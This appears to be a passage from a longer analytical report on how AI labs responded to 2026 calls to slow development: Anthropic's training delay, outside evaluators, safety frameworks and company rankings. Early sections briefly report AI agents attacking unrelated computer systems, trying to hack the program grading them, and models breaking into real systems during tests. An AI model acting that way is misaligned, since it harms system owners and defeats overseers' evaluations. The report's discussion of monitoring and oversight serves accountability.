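The July statement is much harder to connect with a decision. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to it. But Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes a narrower step, with both companies pausing some evaluations while they improved monitoring. Their models had just broken into real computer systems during tests, which was reason enough to pause those tests. Nolan also reports that OpenAI began training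 a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the statement. Staff concern may have made the pauses easier to agree on, but it evidently did not stop large-scale training at OpenAI.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He had already signed the July statement, and Pachocki had endorsed a slowdown on 6 September, two days before Coxon's posts, so both companies were already moving towards this position. Coxon probably still made it harder for them to say less, and gave them a much larger audience. The blogger paddo thinks Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but not the remedy, because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and Amodei did not want to halt training.

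Public dissent is also a poor measure of how much influence staff have. A researcher who persuades a chief executive to delay a model has no reason to resign or call a reporter. Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because he hoped to have that kind of influence. If he or his colleagues succeed, outsiders may have no evidence of it except the company's own account.

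## The 2026 calls to slow down and what the labs then did

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing and wrote that it did not mean halting training or technical progress. His proposal was milder than the temporary ban that Jacob Coxon had suggested.

### The September essay

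Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. An incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. A swarm of the agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program grading them. Some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

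He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely deceive anyone or hack anything, so there was not much misbehaviour to study. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

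1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second depended heavily on the US government because, as Amodei noted, some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need its support.

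Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but did not want Amodei to set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place can gain from an agreement that slows everyone equally. But self-interest does not fully explain why Amodei's position changed after 2023. The best-known proposal that year was a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would have helped Anthropic catch up, since its best model was weaker than GPT-4, but Amodei thought the idea made little sense.

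### Two endorsements, a rejection and an accord

Altman replied within hours that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump said pacing would give China an advantage, and that on 14 September he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

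Grech accuses Altman and Musk of cowardice because neither had defended the proposal by 17 September. Three days of silence is weak evidence for such a serious charge, especially since OpenAI later let in outside assessors. Grech's claim that agreeing required nothing of them is better supported, since Musk's three words did not commit his company to anything and Altman's promise had no date.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

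The accord gave political backing to part of Amodei's first step, because the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The commitments reported in the press cover how companies check their work, not how fast they develop AI. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of Amodei's third step. The administration gave no visible support to his second step, a shared limit on speed.

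### What Anthropic did

Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that Anthropic had already paused some training after Claude's break-ins.

The measures that Amodei announced on 30 November went further:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.
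- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.
- It will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research on making future models more capable.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was in the process of moving more than 100 others.

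Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, not because of any particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

The delay looks like a sacrifice, but outsiders can't tell how large. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one pretraining run and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that, after a public announcement, such a trick would be so blatant that an employee would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but the original schedule for the run would be better evidence.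 Anthropic has not published it, though its embedded evaluators might be able to see it.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that morning. At a market value of about $1 trillion, that is a gain of $70 billion. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, since the shares had been falling sharply and there were unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking. But it suggests that investors did not expect six weeks to do the business much harm.

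The limit on internal use may be the most interesting of these measures. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in the spring, its staff kept using the model, which protected much of the company's lead. This time the company also gave up some of the benefit of internal use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei only as saying that the company delayed "full internal deployment". He did not say for how long, or how many people could still use the model.

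The staff moves are also substantial. The more than 100 people who moved came mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and running the models, and they included several senior leaders. They are only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but they must be a much larger share of those who can do this work.

### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

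Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Their forecasting model treats an AI system's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the lab's methods. Research improves those methods, and it depends on people, computing power for experiments and how much existing AI systems can help. The group runs the model many times with different assumptions and reports the middle result, and the range around it is wide.

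Anthropic has delayed one pretraining run by six weeks without stopping its research. During the delay, its staff will keep finding better methods with help from existing models, and the run that starts in January can use those methods. The main loss is the extra help the new model would have given if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

A simplified calculation shows how small this loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction *g*. Having it 42 days late costs 42*g* days of research at the old speed. Once the model arrives, research goes faster, so the lab makes up the lost ground in

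42*g* / (1 + *g*) days.

If the new model would make research 6% faster (*g* = 6%), later progress is delayed by about 2.4 days. If it would make research 50% faster, the delay is 14 days. These values of *g* are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model has many more parts, but the calculation shows why a delay to one model is much longer than the delay it causes to later progress.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will come from some later model. If the delayed model is the first really dangerous one, the delay would postpone the danger by much closer to six weeks. Lifland also thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It covers only the pretraining delay, not whatever Anthropic loses by moving more than 100 people away from building models.

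The group expects more from waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require:

| Measure | When it applies | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Once | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to the full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
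| 60–90 day wait | Every improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait does more than a six-week delay because the delay happens once and affects one stage of training, while the wait applies to every improved model. Researchers are always two weeks behind their own best model, and the lost help accumulates from one generation to the next. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and it decides which models count as advancing the frontier. If it exempted small improvements and made many of them, the wait would achieve much less than the table suggests.

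Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Anthropic said that it wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. A security team gets the full six extra weeks before there are any weights to steal. Someone who wants governments to have more time before AI can automate its own development gains only two or three days, which is almost worthless. The commercial cost depends on the release date, since customers buy finished models, and Anthropic's next one may arrive up to six weeks later than it would have.

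### What the outside evaluators can publish

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit METR the access that Amodei had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, and that evaluators can look at the evidence on the public's behalf. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people on site, with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

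OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and test its monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

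The rules for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, continuing | Selected models, data, systems and staff, for four months |
| Power to stop a report | None | May ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the lab can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
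| Can the evaluator explain how redactions affected its findings? | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation, for example that the company skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it a good deal of control over testimony from its staff, which is often how outsiders first learn of a problem.

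Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen well, but he thought the programme fell short of what Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than the promise. Both are right about the difference, because a team with an agreed list of materials and a leaving date does not have an employee's access. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still do what Altman promised.

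In October METR reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report under older terms, which let the company veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it had much greater access. Anthropic could not veto this study, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

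The redactions were probably heavier because METR had seen more secrets. METR could still publish its main conclusions, some of which were uncomfortable for Anthropic. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, although they at least know that evidence is missing and that it mattered.

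Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic about the threshold weakens this complaint a little. Gyges's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compares embedded evaluators have legal powers.

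### OpenAI's published loss and its proposal for limits

OpenAI has adopted the new safety requirements it mentioned to Axios and has also begun to write safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to go ahead. Missing evidence can delay a run, but OpenAI decides whether its own argument is good enough.

On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39, which falls to about 1.10 if the probability rises to one in three. METR calculated from OpenAI's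 data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Labs usually keep these figures secret because competitors can use them to judge how well a training method works. Mowshowitz called the publication an "excellent sign". Publishing the figures gave outsiders a measure of progress that did not depend on how a company described its models. OpenAI proposed that the leading labs base shared limits on that measure.

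A limit of this kind could, for example, forbid a lab from training a model below a certain loss on an agreed test until the lab had met a safety standard. Unlike a limit on computing power alone, it would account for better methods as well as more chips. But all the labs would need to use the same test text, and someone would have to keep it out of their training data. Labs also make models much more capable after pretraining, mostly through reinforcement learning, so a company could stay above the limit on loss and still build a far more dangerous system.

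### Limits that suit the companies proposing them

Each company would probably find its own proposal less burdensome than its rivals would. Amodei discusses two ways to slow the whole industry. Governments could cap the computing power labs use for AI research, or they could stop a lab from training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities until its safety and security had improved enough. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. It would also reward Anthropic, which has spent years on safety research and has just moved more people to it. A cap on computing power would hurt Anthropic because of its large computing commitments.

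Anthropic also asks all labs to accept a wait of 60 to 90 days but has adopted only 14 days itself. A long wait would keep the leading company in front if every lab observed it, but might not if only Anthropic did. OpenAI's measure has a similar bias, since it would affect a lab much less if most of that lab's progress came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. If OpenAI already had a model below the agreed level and could keep it, the limit might protect its lead.

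A proposal can still be good when the company making it stands to benefit. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed an international limit on them. It expected to sell substitutes, though historians still argue about how much that mattered. The treaty that followed worked very well. A company's interest is a reason to check its proposal for gaps and to ask whether it would still reduce the danger if a competitor had written it. The waiting period does fairly well on that test. Lifland, who has no stake in Anthropic's success and disagrees with Amodei about a great deal, supports it and would make it longer.

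He is less impressed by rules that let a lab go ahead once it has shown its model is safe enough. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments, and he prefers caps on research computing. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a safety argument is sound, which matters most when the company making the argument is in a hurry.

### Those who want a pause and those who fear China

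Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. It then wants the American government to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would want development to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, and Nolan reports that they called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

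Amodei rejects a halt, as he did in September. But his critics can cite his own argument from September that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the danger. Nothing Anthropic has done alone comes close to providing that much time. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, even the waiting period he wants in law would provide only a few months.

Trump objected that any slowdown helps China. Amodei wrote in November that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer to the objection is that the United States can hold China back in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills meant to hold China back, mostly by restricting its access to advanced chips, which would also weaken some of Anthropic's competitors.

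Someone who thinks the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by three days can't also say it gives China a serious advantage. The longer waiting period is a harder case. If it held American labs back by 3.5 to 5 months and Chinese developers kept their speed, it would use up between a third and four-fifths of the lead. Chinese labs learn partly from the outputs of American models, so they would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

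### What early 2027 could show

Most of these commitments are only weeks old, and the companies that made them can drop them. By the spring there should be much better evidence:

| Commitment | What would show that it held | Who could confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The run starts in January or later, after specific improvements to security and alignment | METR |
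| Its pause on general release | New frontier models reach the public only after outsiders have attacked the improved filters | Outside testers |
| Its 14-day wait | Internal records show two weeks between the end of training and the first use in capabilities research, for every important model | METR |
| Its staff moves | The people who moved are still doing safety work | Anthropic's staff |
| METR's access | METR still has it after publishing something that Anthropic dislikes | METR |
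| OpenAI's assessments | Apollo publishes both of its promised reports, and the pilots lead to continuing access | The four assessors |
| The White House accord | Every company that signed names its outside auditors and publishes some of their findings | The auditors |

Apollo's four months should end around the middle of March. Anthropic has to decide about its training run sooner, and much will depend on what its rivals have released by then. It announced the original delay while its models were still among the best in the world. If OpenAI or Google has just overtaken it and Anthropic's security work is unfinished, waiting longer would be far better evidence of its priorities than that first delay.

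## Comparisons across companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a safety mission. Meta and Musk's xAI also train models at or near the frontier, but neither says it exists to make AI safe. Meta is mainly an advertising business, and xAI's stated purpose is to understand the universe. If a safety mission changes what a company does, the first three companies should behave differently from Meta and xAI when they face similar choices.

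xAI is an awkward case, because Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade and co-founded OpenAI partly for that reason. Its record therefore helps to show whether a founder's fear is enough without a formal commitment.

### What the safety frameworks promise

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, how it reduces the risks, and who is responsible for these tasks.

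On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it never mentioned the subject, 50% if it gave a fair amount of detail with important gaps, and 100% if it was exemplary. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than hedged ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored the fourth. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

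Anthropic came first with 34%, the average of its scores in the four groups (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI scored 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The ranking only partly supports the idea that missions matter. Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead, but DeepMind did no better than Meta, and the two were less than a point apart before rounding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% for promises to halt development if safeguards fall short. The study covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause, so Anthropic might lose its one-point lead over OpenAI in a new assessment.

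Three of the criteria concern culture. On one of them, leaders' commitment to managing risk, Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each scored 50%, while Meta and DeepMind scored 10%. NVIDIA had the highest score for risk culture, 75%, partly because it promises regular safety drills and interviews engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and xAI scored 50% for risk culture, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

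The companies' scores differed more on whether staff can raise concerns. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI only 25%, because its framework included no promise to protect staff from retaliation. Only Anthropic promised not to use contracts to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

These scores rate companies' written frameworks and do not measure their conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a short framework may score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Companies with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them.

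Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, one with a safety mission and one without. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by the example of AI doubling the pace of AI research from 2020–2024 levels. Its new framework removed that number and now lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Neither company clearly explained its changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pledge to pause.

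Comparing risk with competitors is now common. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose frameworks include such comparisons: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Having a safety mission seems to make little difference to whether a company does this.

### Whether companies keep their promises

There is much less research on whether companies do what they promised. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a zero for weight security often means that outsiders can't tell whether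 the company kept its promise.

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all did, so a company evidently doesn't need a safety mission to keep this kind of promise.

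Following the framework afterwards is harder. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. Similarly, Google was late to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. Both companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, which may explain the lapses better than their missions do.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of the companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, publishes it twice a year. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. Seven unpaid outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how to weigh the indicators. An area's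 score is the average of the experts' grades, and a company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on the American scale where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Framework score | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
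| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |

The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In July, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. The three labs with a safety mission averaged 2.32 and the other six 0.75, a much clearer difference than in the framework study.

The reviewers also considered evidence that contradicts a company's documents. xAI's framework did well on culture, but the Index reports no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but it has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

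On existential safety, the area closest to the missions, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+. DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. The reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause. Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ to B- over the period when it dropped its pledge, so the reviewers must have given considerable weight to the rest of the framework.

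Companies in both groups have also pursued military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all once banned it but have since sought defence partnerships. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in one such strike, but that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic did differ from its rivals when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February, but only narrowly.

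### Possible bias in the Index

The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both are among the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, the two could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.14 points (4.3 × 2/10 × 1/6). DeepMind led Meta by 0.69 points, so these two indicators can't explain the gap.

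The choice of reviewers might matter more. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven, runs Encode, the group where Nathan Calvin works. Encode has criticised Anthropic but took the same side as the company on SB 53. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These connections could bias the grades in either direction, and outsiders can't check whether they did because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

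Disclosure probably has a larger effect than any of this. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* attributed the gap between the top three and the rest partly to how little the others disclosed. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. For the first time, xAI did not, which may have contributed to its fall. The Index also uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, so the two rankings are not fully independent.

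### Safety and ethics staff inside companies

Interviews can reveal what documents leave out. In 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published a study of people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. These people worked within their employers' assumptions that technical experts were the best judges, that problems had technical solutions and that the market decided what was possible. They could improve a product much more easily than argue against building it.

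Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila interviewed AI ethics workers at technology companies for a 2023 study. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and had trouble expressing their goals in the numbers managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. People who raised concerns often did so at personal risk, regardless of company policy.

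Both studies are mainly about ethics work at ordinary technology companies, not catastrophic risk at frontier labs. But OpenAI had similar problems in 2024 despite its safety mission. It compressed its testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date and dissolved its superalignment team.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. In the framework study, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail. OpenAI scored 90% for its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without the group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. Curmudgeons are still useful when the chief executive can overrule them, mainly because overruling them leaves a record.

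### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Calvin published a list of nine acts by Anthropic that he thought were hard to reconcile with its mission, and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei replied with his own list, which he said showed that Anthropic had repeatedly chosen safety at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list and summarises Amodei's, which also has nine items.

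| Cited by | Act | Are the facts agreed? | Would any frontier company do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calvin | Started a team to design its own chips | Yes | Yes |
| Calvin | Signed computing deals worth $500 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Calvin | Let Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Calvin | Spent heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Calvin | Dropped its pledge to pause | Yes, but the need for it is disputed | Yes, others weakened theirs |
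| Calvin | Wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework | It exists, but the need for it is disputed | Probably, since laws require a framework |
| Calvin | Played down Claude's break-ins in a letter to Congress | Yes, and Amodei concedes poor handling | Probably |
| Calvin | Said "you can't do safety from second place" | Yes, and Amodei concedes poor handling | Probably |
| Calvin | Gave Congress a draft bill overriding state laws | Yes, but its effect is disputed | Yes, OpenAI and Google also sought preemption |
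| Amodei | Supported SB 53 | Yes | No, OpenAI and Google did not |
| Amodei | Put strict biology filters on its models | Yes | In part, some rivals have similar filters |
| Amodei | Delayed Mythos | Yes, but the cost is disputed | In part |
| Amodei | Published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Yes, but the Pentagon's motive is disputed | No, three rivals accepted them |
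| Amodei | Supported export controls | Yes | No, OpenAI has stopped supporting them |
| Amodei | Refused to sell to companies based in China | Yes | In part |
| Amodei | Published long risk reports and system cards | Yes | In part, laws require some disclosure |
| Amodei | Gave 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | Yes | Not on this scale |

The two men agree on most of the facts. Amodei called the first four items ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his call to slow down. That explains why Anthropic signed the computing deals, but the contracts still bind it. The remark about second place came after the White House accord and was stronger than what Amodei himself wrote on the subject a month later.

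Amodei's entries vary widely in cost. Publishing an essay is nearly free. Supporting export controls may help Anthropic, since the controls also weaken its Chinese competitors. The ban on Chinese customers was more expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic extended it to companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would reduce sales by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. On biology filters, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in its tests and had blocked what might have been real attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

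Amodei argued that his list "far outweigh[s]" Calvin's. But each man chose his own examples, so counting them proves nothing, and the lists also support different claims. Competitors would do nearly everything on Calvin's list, so it is good evidence that Anthropic often behaves like them but poor evidence that it is worse. Amodei's best examples, the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the support for SB 53, show that Anthropic sometimes behaves differently. Mowshowitz agrees that the acts on Amodei's list required sacrifices and doubts that any was a hidden scheme, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

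### Other explanations for the differences

With only three mission labs and a handful of comparable companies, nobody can statistically separate the effect of a mission from other differences between them, such as regulation. California and the European Union now require large developers to have safety frameworks, so having one is weaker evidence of a company's motives than it was in 2023. Regulation can't explain the whole ranking, since Mistral is based in the European Union and came last. Chinese companies face rules that put less emphasis on voluntary public documents, and the institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules to make the comparison fairer.

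Customers also matter, but selling to businesses does not guarantee a good framework. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which want evidence that a model is secure, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Microsoft and Amazon also sell to businesses, yet their frameworks scored only 18%. Both are among the largest companies in the world, so size and money do not guarantee a good framework either. Small companies such as Magic and Cohere may score badly partly because they have fewer people to write a framework.

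It can also be hard to tell whether a company is acting on principle or protecting its business. In July 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter, led by NVIDIA's chief executive, against restricting models that anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the refusal as defending the business of selling access to closed models. But Google and OpenAI depend on the same business and also lose customers to free models, and both signed, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why Anthropic declined.

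Researchers' choice of employer is probably the hardest factor to account for. People who worry about AI tend to join Anthropic, and they would probably have pushed for better safeguards anywhere. Suppose 300 such researchers would have split evenly among three labs, but one lab's safety mission attracts 240 of them. That lab will look much more careful than before and the other two less careful, even if the industry is no safer overall. Comparing the labs would then show a real difference between them but exaggerate how much good the mission did.

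Imitation, by contrast, can make the gap between Anthropic's and Meta's scores understate what Anthropic's mission has achieved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's original policy with encouraging rivals to adopt similar ones. If Meta wrote a better framework because Anthropic had published one, part of Meta's 21% is due to Anthropic. A more successful race to the top would therefore narrow the gap.
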